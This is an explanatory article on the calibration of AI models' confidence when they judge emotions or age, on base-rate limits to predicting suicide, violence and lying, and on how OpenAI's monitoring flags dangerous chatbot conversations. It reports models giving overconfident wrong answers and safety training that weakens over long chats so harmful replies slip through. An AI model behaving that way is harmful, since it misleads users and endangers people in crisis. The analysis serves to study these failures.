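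Some of the newest models are much better calibrated. Ibrahim and Zaki's September 2026 study covered tasks such as labelling emotion, politeness and empathy. Across 15 tasks, the median expected calibration error (ECE) of stated confidence was 0.066 for Claude Opus 5, 0.073 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 0.075 for Claude Sonnet 5, but 0.233 for both GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the median task, Sonnet 5 stated at least 90% confidence for about 10% of the texts, and 94% of those labels were correct. GPT-5.6 Sol did so for 76% of the texts, and 74% of those labels were correct. The study compared the models' labels with one benchmark label per text, so these figures don't show how often the models were right about what a writer felt.

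Good calibration on one task is also weak evidence of good calibration on another. Ibrahim and Zaki tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each permitted label instead of writing text. Its expected calibration error was 0.063 for recognising features of Indian English and 0.538 for judging empathy in peer-support conversations. Its confidence was at least 90% on 78% of the empathy items, but only 38% of those answers were correct.

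### Which answer the seventeen-year-old wrote

*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested confidence on a case where writing style points to the wrong person. Three students, a male aged 17, a woman aged 28 and a man aged 45, had answered "What is happiness? Are you happy?" by hand for extra credit in a community-college biology final. The 17-year-old wrote the most formal answer, which called happiness a concept with numerous interpretations. The 45-year-old wrote about wanting season tickets for ice hockey.

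In July 2026, Lee asked six models to match the answers to the writers and to give a confidence from 0 to 100 for each match. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Lee ran 1,081 sessions and excluded six faulty ones, which left 3,225 usable responses. The first three columns cover only sessions without background on the texts, while the correlations also include sessions with added context.

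| Model | Correct matches | Average confidence | 17-year-old's answer given to an adult | Correlation between confidence and correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 8% | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 29% | −0.14 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | −0.02 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 81% | −0.21 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 81% | −0.27 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 90% | 0.02 |

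Only Claude Fable 5 was more confident when it was right, and the correlation was weak. Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o were more confident when they were wrong, so checking only their least confident matches would have tended to miss the errors. For GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek, the correlation was indistinguishable from zero. Much like the program that always gives the average, GPT-5.6 Sol gave confidence levels that matched its accuracy overall but did not help identify which matches were correct.

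Small changes to the prompt affected accuracy. Claude's accuracy fell from 94% to 69% when Lee mentioned that the texts came from a community-college biology final. GPT-5.6 Sol's rose from 63% to 84% when the prompt included a note that writers may adapt their style to their audience. Without the list of possible writers, every model did much worse on the 17-year-old's answer. Even Gemini, the best, gave an age within three years of the true one, or a range that included it, in only a third of trials.

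The study has serious limits. All 3,225 responses concern the same three short texts, in one language and on one topic, and Lee chose texts in which style and age conflict. A model whose confidence matches its accuracy on ordinary writing would look overconfident on these texts, so the percentages don't show how often models misjudge age in general. With so few texts, confidently misreading one of them can make a model's correlation negative. Each model's confidence also varied little, which makes a strong correlation unlikely. Lee did not test human readers, who might have made the same mistake, and no longer has the signed originals. The study does show that high confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy when the usual cues were misleading.

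### Why inner states are hard to calibrate on

When a system labels an employee as stressed, its developers usually don't find out whether the label was right, so they can't measure how often its "80%" is correct or train it on the results. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check their forecasts against the weather every day. Training may also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. Hu and colleagues argue that most tests of language models mark answers only as right or wrong, which rewards guessing over admitting uncertainty.

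Where labels exist, people often disagree about them. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the raters chose the same emotion for only 13.6% of the Reddit comments in GoEmotions. If three of five readers see annoyance in a message, 60% confidence in annoyance is well calibrated to readers' judgments but may be badly calibrated to what writers report feeling.

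Inoshita and colleagues also ran four models 40 times on each of 2,000 comments. The variation in a model's answers correlated with disagreement among human raters at only 0.20 to 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the probabilities of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the dataset. The models' inconsistency is a poor guide to which comments people find ambiguous. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models disagree with people mostly on texts that also divide human coders, so a mismatch with a label is not always the model's error.

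A fluent explanation can make a model's guess seem better supported than it is. If a manager asks why "Fine. You'll have it tonight" suggests stress, the answer may point to the short sentences and the missing greeting. This explanation adds no evidence beyond the message, but it may make the inference more persuasive. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites research in which explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those were right or wrong.

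After most sessions in Lee's study, Lee revealed the true writers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations, far more often than any other model, yet it had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence. It could not use these explanations in later sessions, because each session started afresh. But a model's skill at explaining its errors evidently doesn't show that it makes few of them.

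### Recalibration on local data

Recalibration replaces a model's raw confidence with the accuracy observed at that level. An employer might collect several hundred messages whose writers have reported their stress, find that inferences with 90% confidence were right 65% of the time, and treat "90%" as 65% from then on. A common method, Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve:

q = 1 / (1 + e^−(as + b))

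Here, s is the raw confidence, q is the corrected one, and a and b are numbers chosen to fit the labelled examples. Wang and colleagues fitted such curves to 1,000 examples per dataset. GPT-5-mini's ECE fell from 0.53 to 0.03, and its Brier score from 0.49 to 0.16. However, this kind of recalibration can't improve discrimination, and the corrected values hardly distinguished good scores from bad ones because they tended to cluster near the average accuracy.

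For this reason, the researchers prefer temperature scaling, which uses a single number to adjust how extreme the probabilities are. Their own results give it little support, since most of the Brier scores after scaling were about 0.25, which a program could get by always stating 50%. Training a small BERT classifier on GPT-5-nano's scores and stated confidence worked better, lowering the average ECE from 0.40 to 0.23.

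The labelled examples need to come from the setting where the system will be used and cover the same state it will infer. Ibrahim and Zaki recommend a small labelled set for each quality measured, because Jev's calibration varied so much between tasks. The correction also has to change if stress becomes more or less common, and it helps less when people disagree about the labels. Inoshita and colleagues' best method brought three models' answers only 12% to 14% closer to the spread of human judgements, and it made a fourth model slightly worse.

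### Repeated sampling

If a model gives different answers to the same question, at least some are wrong, but repeating the same answer is much weaker evidence that the answer is right. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers to difficult science and mathematics questions. The correlation between how consistently a model answered and whether its most common answer was correct ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. When GPT-4.1, a model from 2025, gave the same answer to a science question at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases.

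Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) ran a small test with 100 trivia questions in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUC of about 0.95 for two model families, while agreement with three further samples reached only 0.77 to 0.79. All three samples agreed with 6 of the 17 wrong answers. Sampling also did worse than stated confidence on Wang and colleagues' social science texts, with a higher expected calibration error (ECE) for seven of the eight models.

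Asking several models helps somewhat to identify emotion. In *Emotion is Not Just a Label* (2026), the majority label of three models matched the human majority for 58.1% of passages. When all three models agreed, the figure was 65.8%. They agreed on 85.2% of passages, so unanimity was too common to be a strong sign of accuracy.

### Abstaining

A system can decline to answer when its confidence is below a threshold. *DepressLLM* (2025) describes a model that looks for depression in people's accounts of their lives. Its confidence came from token probabilities, and when it answered only the 67.7% of cases in which it was most confident, 80.0% of its answers were correct. When the researchers used the model's stated confidence instead, raising the threshold made performance worse.

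The system can also pass uncertain cases to a more accurate model. Ibrahim and Zaki kept Jev's labels when its confidence was at least 80% and sent the rest to Gemini 3.8 Flash. This combination had a median accuracy of 67.4%, compared with 67.8% for Gemini alone, and cost 56% as much.

Letting models decide when to abstain works less well. In *When Confidence Fails*, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) gave five models 500 medical exam questions, then replaced each correct answer with the option "insufficient information". The models chose that option only 16% to 38% of the time. GPT-5 was well calibrated on the original questions, with 83% accuracy and 81% confidence. On the altered questions, it abstained 19% of the time and its confidence still averaged 69%. Llama 3's stated confidence averaged 97%, although its token probabilities averaged 28%. Newer models may abstain more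 readily. In Lee's study, GPT-5.6 Sol refused to match the texts in 15 sessions, sometimes saying that nobody can reliably infer age or gender from an anonymous writing sample.

### Asking the person

A workplace assistant that suspects stress could ask, "Is tonight realistic, or would tomorrow be better?" The answer would be more direct evidence than any analysis of the word "Fine", and it would provide feedback for recalibrating the assistant's confidence. Developers may have to build in such questions, since language models were three times less likely than people to ask for clarification in research cited by Hu and colleagues.

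Asking people works only for things they know and are willing to disclose. A stressed employee who expects the manager to read the answer may say that everything is fine, and a system that recalibrates on that answer will learn from a false label.

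## Rare events and false alarms: how base rates limit prediction

A lie detector can be right most of the time and still be wrong in nearly all its accusations. Imagine one that recognises 75% of lies and 75% of truths, about the average for published lie classifiers. A company runs it on progress reports from 1,000 employees, 20 of whom (2%) are lying. (The company is invented.)

| | Lying | Honest | Total |
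|---|---|---|---|
| Accused | 15 | 245 | 260 |
| Not accused | 5 | 735 | 740 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Suppose a system screens 1,000 employees, 20 of whom are lying, and correctly classifies 75% of the liars and 75% of the honest employees. It flags 15 liars and 245 honest employees, so only about 6% of the 260 people it flags are lying. Most of the flags are false because honest employees outnumber liars by 49 to 1. A clean result also adds little information, since it lowers the chance that an employee is lying only from 2% to 0.7%.

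### Bayes' rule and the likelihood ratio

The 6% is the detector's positive predictive value (PPV). To calculate it for any system, let π be the base rate, s the sensitivity and q the false positive rate. True cases that the system flags make up sπ of the population, and non-cases that it flags make up q(1 − π). Bayes' rule gives the share of flags that are correct:

PPV = sπ / (sπ + q(1 − π))

For the company, this is 0.015 / (0.015 + 0.245), or 5.8%. The same rule is easier to use with odds, which compare the number of cases with the number of non-cases:

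odds after a flag = π / (1 − π) × s / q

The first part is the odds before the flag, and s / q is the likelihood ratio. The detector's ratio is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3, so a flag raises the odds of lying from 1:49 to 3:49, a 5.8% probability, as before. This form separates the population's base rate from the system's likelihood ratio. A company that knows the ratio can therefore work out the PPV for a new population from its base rate, as long as cases and non-cases there resemble those in the original test.

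Psychologists have known about this problem since the 1950s. Rosen's *Detection of Suicidal Patients* (1954) used suicide to show the limits of predicting any infrequent event. Meehl and Rosen's *Antecedent probability and the efficiency of psychometric signs, patterns, or cutting scores* (1955) argued that any psychological test is efficient only if it leads to more correct decisions than the base rates alone. The lie detector fails this standard because the company would be right about 98% of its employees if it assumed that everyone was honest. Compared with that assumption, each correct accusation adds one right answer and each false accusation removes one, so a flag improves on the base rate only if its PPV is above 50%. Meehl and Rosen also complained that test developers "virtually never" reported base rates, which made most tests impossible to evaluate.

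The same test can be reliable in one setting and unreliable in another. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review for the US government, considered a polygraph with an AUC of 0.80 and a threshold that catches half of all liars. If half the suspects in a criminal investigation are guilty, 81% of those who fail the test are lying. If one employee in 1,000 is a security threat, 0.4% of the employees who fail are threats.

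Changing the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. In another of the council's examples, a better test, with an AUC of 0.90, screens 10,000 employees, 10 of whom are spies. A threshold that catches 8 of the spies also flags 1,598 loyal employees. A threshold that flags fewer people reduces that number to 39, but misses 8 of the 10 spies.

### The Likelihood Ratio Wall

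Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, turns the calculation round and asks how strong a flag must be to reach a chosen PPV, α:

likelihood ratio ≥ α / (1 − α) × (1 − π) / π

| Base rate | Ratio needed for a PPV of 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 9 | 27 | 81 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 2% | 16.3 | 49 | 147 | 441 |
| 1% | 33 | 99 | 297 | 891 |

At a base rate of 1%, a flag needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to be right half the time. This ratio is the share of true cases flagged divided by the share of non-cases flagged. To reach 99, a system that catches every true case can wrongly flag no more than about 1% of non-cases. If it catches only half of the true cases, the limit is about 0.5%.

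Pollanen examines software that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will commit a violent offence if released before trial. Published evidence suggests that these tools have likelihood ratios of about 2 to 6. For COMPAS, a commercial tool, Pollanen calculated a ratio of 4.3 from the records of 4,743 people in Broward County, Florida. Police rearrested 17.3% of them for a violent offence, and 47% of the tool's high-risk flags were correct. At a base rate of 3%, which is more typical of violent rearrest before trial, 12% of flags would be correct with the same ratio.

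The same calculation applies to text. The 2019 BERT model that labelled Reddit passages for stress flagged 87% of the stressed passages and 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of 2.8. Three quarters of its flags were correct, but only because about half the passages came from stressed writers. If 5% of the messages in an office expressed stress, a model with the same ratio would be correct in about 13% of its flags. The AUC wouldn't reflect this drop, because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

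One objection to Pollanen's argument is that judges detain the defendants they consider most dangerous, so rearrests among released defendants may understate the true base rate. Pollanen replies that doubling the base rate from 3% to 6% would lower the required ratio only from 32 to about 16, still far above 6. This reply seems sound for the tools in question, which have ratios of 2 to 6 and rely mostly on criminal history and administrative records. But the required ratio is a rearrangement of Bayes' rule and doesn't rule out stronger evidence. A detailed written threat could be much stronger evidence than a list of past arrests, although few people who go on to commit violence may write one.

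### Recalibration and changed base rates

Recalibration can't raise the likelihood ratio, for the same reason that it can't improve discrimination. If an employer relabels "90%" as "65%" and lowers the threshold for action to match, it flags exactly the same employees. Pollanen proves this for any strictly increasing function f. A score S is at or above a threshold t exactly when f(S) is at or above f(t), so sensitivity, the false positive rate and their ratio all stay the same. Methods that merge neighbouring scores into one value can lose information but can't add any. Raising the best achievable ratio requires new evidence about each person.

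A changed base rate does call for recalibration. Developers often train a system on equal numbers of cases and non-cases, since a system that sees very few cases has little to learn from. Its scores then assume a base rate of 50%. To correct a score for the population where the system will be used, multiply its odds by the change in the base-rate odds:

corrected odds = odds of the score × (new base-rate odds / training base-rate odds)

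A score of 90% has odds of 9 to 1. The training odds were 1 to 1. If 1% of the new population are cases, the new odds are 1 to 99, so the corrected odds are 9/99, or 1 to 11, a probability of about 8%. By the same calculation, a score of 99% becomes a probability of 50%, and a score of 50% becomes 1%.

The correction assumes the score was well calibrated on the balanced data and only the base rate has changed. If the developers trained the system to separate desperate posts from cheerful ones, its training data probably included few posts from people who were merely tired or sarcastic, so even 8% may be too high.

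The new base rate is also hard to measure when it is low. If the true rate was 1%, a random sample of 1,000 people would contain about ten cases. But a count of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%, so a score of 90% could mean a probability anywhere from 4% to 14%.

### Heavier surveillance of one group

Pollanen also shows how closer surveillance can make a system less precise for the people being watched. Many court tools add up recorded risk markers, such as past arrests and missed court dates. Where police patrol more heavily, people who will never commit a violent offence collect more of these markers, so more of these people score above the tool's threshold.

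In Pollanen's example, two groups have the same 3% base rate of offending, and a tool counts how many of ten markers each person has. Each marker is equally common in both groups among people who will offend, but among those who won't, it appears in 15% of the less policed group and 35% of the more policed one.

| | Less policed | More policed |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 62.4% | 62.4% |
| False positive rate | 1.1% | 14.8% |
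| Likelihood ratio | 56.7 | 4.2 |
| PPV | 64% | 11% |

Although the groups offend equally often, a flag is about six times as likely to be correct in the less policed group. Setting a separate threshold for each group wouldn't remove the disadvantage, because under these assumptions the highest ratio achievable at any threshold is lower for the more policed group.

The size of the gap comes from the numbers Pollanen chose, and no real court tool is known to have a ratio near 57 for any group. Heavy policing may also add markers for people who do offend, which would narrow the gap. In one variant that assumes this, the PPV was still about five times as high in the less policed group. The Broward County data fit the prediction. Black defendants had 1.8 times as many recorded risk factors as White defendants on average, but 2.9 times the false positive rate. However, these data can't show how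 much of the difference is due to policing.

Reading more of a person's messages can also make a company more likely to investigate that person by mistake. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system flags 1% of messages from harmless employees and 10% of messages from employees who are a threat, and the company investigates anyone with at least one flag. If it reads ten messages from each person, it will investigate 65% of the threats and 10% of the others, making threats about 7 times as likely to be investigated. If it reads 100, it will investigate practically all the threats but also 63% of the others, and the ratio falls to 1.6. The one-flag rule is at fault, since a hundred messages contain more evidence than ten. The company would use that evidence better by investigating people with an unusually high share of flagged messages.

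### Fifty-three studies of suicide and self-harm

Researchers have tested the prediction of rare behaviour most thoroughly for suicide. *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) followed 4,800 people admitted to a US veterans' hospital. Many measures correlated with later suicide, but every attempt to identify which patients would die by suicide missed many of them and produced too many false alarms to be workable.

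Machine learning has not solved the problem. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, PLOS Medicine, 2025) is a meta-analysis of 53 studies, with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. The pooled likelihood ratios ranged from 6.5 to 9.9, depending on the outcome and study design. At the studies' own base rates, the PPV was 6% for suicide, 9% for suicide and self-harm combined, and 16 to 17% for self-harm. In the studies that followed whole groups of patients over time, the algorithms classified as low risk more than half of the patients who later harmed themselves or died by suicide.

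The meta-analysis also shows how the PPV of a hypothetical algorithm would vary between populations. The table gives some of the results for outcomes within a year.

| Outcome | Base rate | PPV at a ratio of 10 | PPV at a ratio of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 0.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 51% |
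| Self-harm after discharge from a psychiatric hospital | 6.5% | 41% | 78% |
| Self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 91% |

The higher figures are less useful than they look because clinicians most need to know who is in danger in the next days or weeks, and fewer events happen in a shorter period. In the year after leaving a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% of people harm themselves, but only 2.1% in the first four weeks. Over those four weeks, even a likelihood ratio of 20 would give a PPV of 30%.

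Study design can also inflate a PPV. One study in the meta-analysis tested an algorithm on 600 children from emergency departments, 47% of whom had harmed themselves, and 90% of the algorithm's flags were correct. With the same likelihood ratio of 10.4, only about 17% of flags would be correct in a group where 2% of children had harmed themselves.

Most of the data came from health records, insurance claims and national registries. Some studies analysed clinicians' notes, but none used conversations with a chatbot. The pooled ratios are therefore weak evidence of how well a system could predict suicide from chat. Someone may tell a chatbot about a plan that no health record mentions, but the company running it may not know about the person's diagnoses or earlier attempts. The base rate will have the same effect whatever the source of the data.

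### Studies with much higher ratios

Five of the 53 studies have likelihood ratios above 50, but the highest, 853.5, is probably an error in the meta-analysis, so it is weak evidence that better methods can get past the limit. That ratio is listed for *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data* (Coley, Liao and colleagues, 2023), which tested a model on 3.75 million mental health visits, 710 of them followed by suicide within 90 days. With the listed sensitivity of 39%, a ratio of 853.5 would mean that the model flagged only about 2,000 visits. But the strictest threshold the paper describes was meant to flag the riskiest 1%, or about 37,500 visits. At that threshold, the ratio could hardly exceed 100 even if the model caught every suicide.

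The next highest ratio, 99.5, comes from *Explainable artificial intelligence models for predicting risk of suicide* (Gholi Zadeh Kharrat, Gagne and colleagues, 2024), which compared people in Quebec who had died by suicide with a 1% sample of the population. Suicides made up about 1.4% of the test data, compared with a real rate of about 0.011% a year. At the real rate, a ratio of 99.5 would give a PPV of about 1%. The listed sensitivity is only 8%. The ratio may also be too high, because the meta-analysis lists a PPV of 58% for this study, while the paper's own summary gives at best 25% for men and 19% for women.

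A study of 390 French emergency patients found a ratio of 92, but that figure depends on just three false alarms, and three more would have halved it. A US hospital study found a ratio of 62, but its algorithm missed 93% of the people who harmed themselves.

The strongest exception is a 2015 study of 82,500 US veterans of the Gulf War, which used an algorithm to analyse the text of their medical records. The algorithm's ratio was 55, and 60% of its flags were correct, but it missed nearly three quarters of the cases. A replication would need to check that the notes didn't already describe the behaviour the algorithm was supposed to predict. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

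### Cheap responses to weak flags

A PPV of 5% is unacceptable for locking someone up but may be good enough for a friendly phone call. Let B be the benefit of responding to a true case and C the harm of responding to a non-case. Responding does more good than harm if

PPV / (1 − PPV) > C / B

If an unnecessary call does 1/200 as much harm as a necessary call does good, a PPV of 0.5% is enough to justify calling. Police visits need a PPV above 33% if an unnecessary visit does half as much harm as a necessary one does good.

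Spittal and colleagues describe a simulation that supports using weak flags in this way. An algorithm with a specificity of 95% could make it cost-effective to contact and follow up the people it flagged if its sensitivity was at least 17%. For cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment, the sensitivity had to be at least 36%. These figures correspond to likelihood ratios of 3.4 and 7.2, which many existing algorithms reach.

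Spittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They object that most people who need help would score below the threshold and miss out. They prefer to assess every patient who comes to hospital after self-harm and offer them all effective aftercare. Their argument is strong where everyone in the group can get help, but weaker where there are too few clinicians, because choosing people at random would miss even more of those in danger. Some responses are easy enough to offer everyone without prediction, such as showing every user of a service the number of a crisis line.

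Responses that seem harmless can also cause problems. The National Research Council warns that routine polygraph tests can lower morale, put good people off applying and make managers careless about other security measures. It recommends that agencies treat a failed test as a reason to investigate further, not as grounds for action against an employee.

### Groups with higher base rates

Restricting predictions to people already at high risk raises the PPV. *A proof-of-concept machine learning model for short-term suicide risk stratification* (2026) describes a model for young patients with depression. The model classified a tenth of the patients as high risk, and 20% of that group attempted suicide, compared with 3.6% of the rest. This difference is useful if it holds up, but the study was so small that the true risk in the flagged group could be anywhere from 1.4 to 22 times that in the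 rest. Patients the model had not flagged made about 62% of the attempts, because they outnumbered the flagged patients nine to one.

Suicide is rare even in high-risk groups. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (Yang, Mitra and colleagues, 2025) used health records and clinical notes to predict suicide among US veterans leaving psychiatric hospitals. The 5% of discharges with the highest predicted risk accounted for 45% of the suicides in the next 180 days, but only 1.6% of those discharges were followed by a suicide in that period. For predictions covering the first seven days, only 0.19% of the flagged discharges were.

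Even these results may be too favourable. Yang and colleagues report that the riskiest 20% of discharges accounted for 91% of the suicides over 180 days, which implies an AUC of at least 0.73, but they report an AUC of 0.64. Their expected calibration error is 0.014, an average error of 1.4 percentage points. That is about nine times the suicide rate in the study, where about 0.15% of hospital stays were followed by a suicide within 180 days of discharge.

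Evidence used to place someone in a high-risk group can't be counted again when estimating their risk within that group. An algorithm may do well in the general population largely because it picks out people with a history of self-harm. Among patients who have all harmed themselves, that history doesn't distinguish one from another, so the algorithm's likelihood ratio will probably be lower than in the general population.

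### Second tests and combined evidence

Two tests are better than one if their errors are independent, because their likelihood ratios then multiply. If the company in the first example ran a second, unrelated lie detector with a ratio of 3 on the 260 accused employees, the odds would rise from 3:49 to 9:49, a PPV of 16%. Using four such tests in total would raise the PPV to 62%. But each test clears a quarter of the remaining liars, so only about 6 of the original 20 would fail all four.

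In practice, errors are rarely independent. *Application of Bayes' Theorem in Valuating Depression Tests Performance* notes that the results of imperfect tests are generally correlated even among people with the same true condition. Two language models that read the same curt message are likely to make the same mistake. Suppose the second detector flags 90% of the liars the first one caught, but also 60% of the honest people the first one wrongly accused. The ratio of those two rates is only 1.5, so the PPV rises from 6% to 8%.

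A good second test therefore uses different evidence, such as a file's editing history instead of another model's reading of the same e-mail. The National Research Council points out that doctors screening for a rare disease usually have either a far more accurate test than the polygraph or a better follow-up test for people who screen positive. It knew of no such follow-up test for the polygraph.

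Vanderplas and Vanderplas, in *Multiple-Versus Single-Index Predictors of Dangerousness, Suicide, and Other Rare Behaviors*, argue that the problem of false alarms is limited to predictions from a single measure. In their example, the base rate is 100 in 100,000, and a rule that combines three variables identifies 70% of the cases with no false alarms. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because a system that never raises a false alarm has an infinite likelihood ratio. But if the rule wrongly flagged one non-case in 1,000, its PPV would fall from 100% to 41%. The algorithms in the 2025 meta-analysis also combined many variables, and their pooled likelihood ratios were still below 10.

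### How people using AI neglect base rates

People who receive a flag often ignore the base rate when they judge what it means. *Base-Rate Error in the Interpretation of Immunohistochemistry* describes a question that David Eddy put to about 100 physicians. A woman with a 1% risk of breast cancer has a positive mammogram. The test detects 79.2% of cancers and clears 90.4% of women without cancer. Her chance of having cancer is 7.7%, but physicians often confuse this probability with the test's sensitivity and give a far higher answer.

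Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025), in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, studied how people make decisions with advice from an AI system. They asked 46 people in the United Kingdom to decide from lists of symptoms whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. The instructions described colds as the most common human disease and dengue as very rare in Europe. Participants chose a diagnosis, saw the AI's and could then change their answer. Each participant used two systems, one trained on equal numbers of cases of the three diseases and one on data in which about 90% of the cases were dengue.

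The researchers deliberately picked symptoms that don't clearly point to one disease, so somebody who took the base rates seriously would hardly ever have chosen dengue. Before seeing any advice, participants chose dengue about 63 times for every 100 times they chose a cold. This suggests that they neglected the base rates, although the researchers see little neglect because dengue was the less popular choice.

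Advice from the balanced system lowered the odds of choosing dengue over a cold by about a fifth, while advice from the dengue-heavy system raised them by more than half. As the trials went on, participants using the dengue-heavy system also became more likely to choose dengue before they saw its advice. But when they were wrong and the system was right, they switched to its answer only 12% of the time on average, compared with 55% for the balanced system. The study was small and the participants were not doctors. The researchers also made half of each system's diagnoses wrong, so people might respond differently to a more accurate system.

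Shavit (2026), in *Two base rates, two weights*, notes that Koehler disputed in 1996 that base-rate neglect is universal, and that most demonstrations of the neglect use problems with very low base rates. Suicide, violence and spying also have very low base rates.

People make fewer of these errors when they see counts of people instead of percentages. Pollanen proposes a label in this style for court risk reports, so judges would see that a high-risk flag for violence is correct about one time in nine. Pollanen did not test whether the label would change judges' decisions.

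## Detecting plans for suicide or violence in chatbot conversations

Companies that run chatbots look for signs of suicide and violence among hundreds of millions of people, almost none of whom will act. Users describe their thoughts in their own words, sometimes only days before acting on them, and health records rarely contain this kind of evidence. But many people write about harm for reasons other than planning it, so a system has to estimate how close the writer is to acting.

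### From mentioning harm to doing it

| Degree | Suicide | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | "My uncle killed himself." | "There was another shooting on the news." |
| Wish | "I wish I were dead." | "I hope somebody hurts him." |
| Intention | "I'm going to end my life." | "I'm going to hurt him." |
| Plan | An intention with a method, place or time | An intention with a target, method, place or time |
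| Act | "I've taken an overdose." | "I'm outside his house with a knife." |

People don't always move through these degrees in order. Some wish to be dead for years without intending to act on it, and others act on impulse without ever making a plan. Each degree also calls for a different response. A user who mentions an uncle's suicide may want to talk about grief and could take a crisis line number as a brush-off, but a user who has taken an overdose needs an ambulance, whatever they intended.

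### Four readings of one sentence

A user who writes, "By Friday they'll all be sorry," could be a novelist, a researcher, an angry employee or someone planning an attack.

| Reading | Earlier in the conversation | Further evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction | Chapters about a character called Daniel | The sentence fits the plot, and the user edits it for style |
| Research | Questions about how chatbots handle threats | The user sends many similar threats with different names |
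| Venting | A complaint about colleagues who took credit for the user's work | The user calms down and discusses next week's meetings |
| Real plan | Anger at a real school or workplace | The user has a weapon, or asks when the building is busy |

The sentence doesn't even show whether the writer means to hurt other people or to die and leave them with regrets.

A contextual detail helps identify a real plan only if it is more common among people with real plans than among everyone else. Precise detail about weapons is less informative than it seems, because thriller writers also want to be accurate. Steps the user has taken in their own life, such as buying a weapon or giving away a pet, are better evidence.

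Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, argues that a chatbot conversation is easier to judge than a search query because it contains much more text. But in *When chatbots are used to plan violence*, a New York Times article reprinted in The Star, he also says that fiction, fantasy and researchers who invent credible threats to test chatbots can cause false alarms. Sean Zadig, Yahoo's chief information security officer, describes checking where a user lives, what they have posted elsewhere and whether they could carry out the threat, and much of that information is outside the conversation.

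A story can also disguise a real plan. Transluce, a research organisation, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 versions of AI models. In its August 2026 results, newer models handled obvious crises much better than older ones. But recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested the story was about the user's own suicide. Refusing every such request would fail people who write about suicide for literary reasons or to make sense of a death.

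Practical questions are also ambiguous, because people can ask them for harmless reasons. Matthew Livelsberger blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a Las Vegas hotel on New Year's Day 2025, killing himself and injuring seven bystanders. Five days earlier, he had asked ChatGPT about an explosive material, how much of it he could legally buy, and which phones he could activate without giving personal information. A target shooter might ask about the material and a privacy enthusiast about the phones, so the combination is more suspicious than either question alone. According to The Star, an OpenAI investigator looked for his conversations only after the police had identified him.

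### OpenAI's monitoring system, step by step

The chatbot itself makes the first assessment of a user's message. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, acknowledge the user's feelings and suggest a crisis line, such as 988 in the United States or Samaritans in the United Kingdom. Separate classifiers block replies that break these rules. OpenAI acknowledged two weaknesses in this stage in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025). Classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was, and the model's safety training could become less reliable over a long conversation. For example, ChatGPT might suggest a hotline when a user first mentioned suicide but give a harmful answer many messages later.

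Other software scans for activity that staff should review. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. These tools analyse behaviour as well as text. After the Las Vegas explosion, OpenAI set up an internal channel called AutoInvestigator, which alerts staff when a user's activity seems to be getting more dangerous.

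Some warning signs appear only across several conversations. A user might write about despair on Monday and ask an ordinary-sounding question about medicines on Thursday. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. A model trained for the task writes the notes, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

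A safety summary is an explicit model of the user, so a mistake in it can make a later, innocent request look dangerous. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the summaries averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance but 4.34 for factual accuracy. If the scale starts at 1, the accuracy average could mean that most summaries had small errors, or that five in six were perfect and the rest completely wrong. The time limit at least prevents a mistake from affecting a user indefinitely.

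OpenAI also tested whether the changes improved ChatGPT's replies. In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across separate conversations, the increases were 39% and 52% with GPT-5.5 Instant. OpenAI did not publish the starting rates, so these figures don't show how often the system still fails. A 50% increase could be a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%.

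When the software flags an account, trained staff review the flagged material, the surrounding conversation and any relevant pattern of behaviour. They can dismiss the case, act on a breach of the rules or pass it on for a deeper investigation. In that investigation, staff assess the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases.

The possible responses differ greatly in how much they affect the user.

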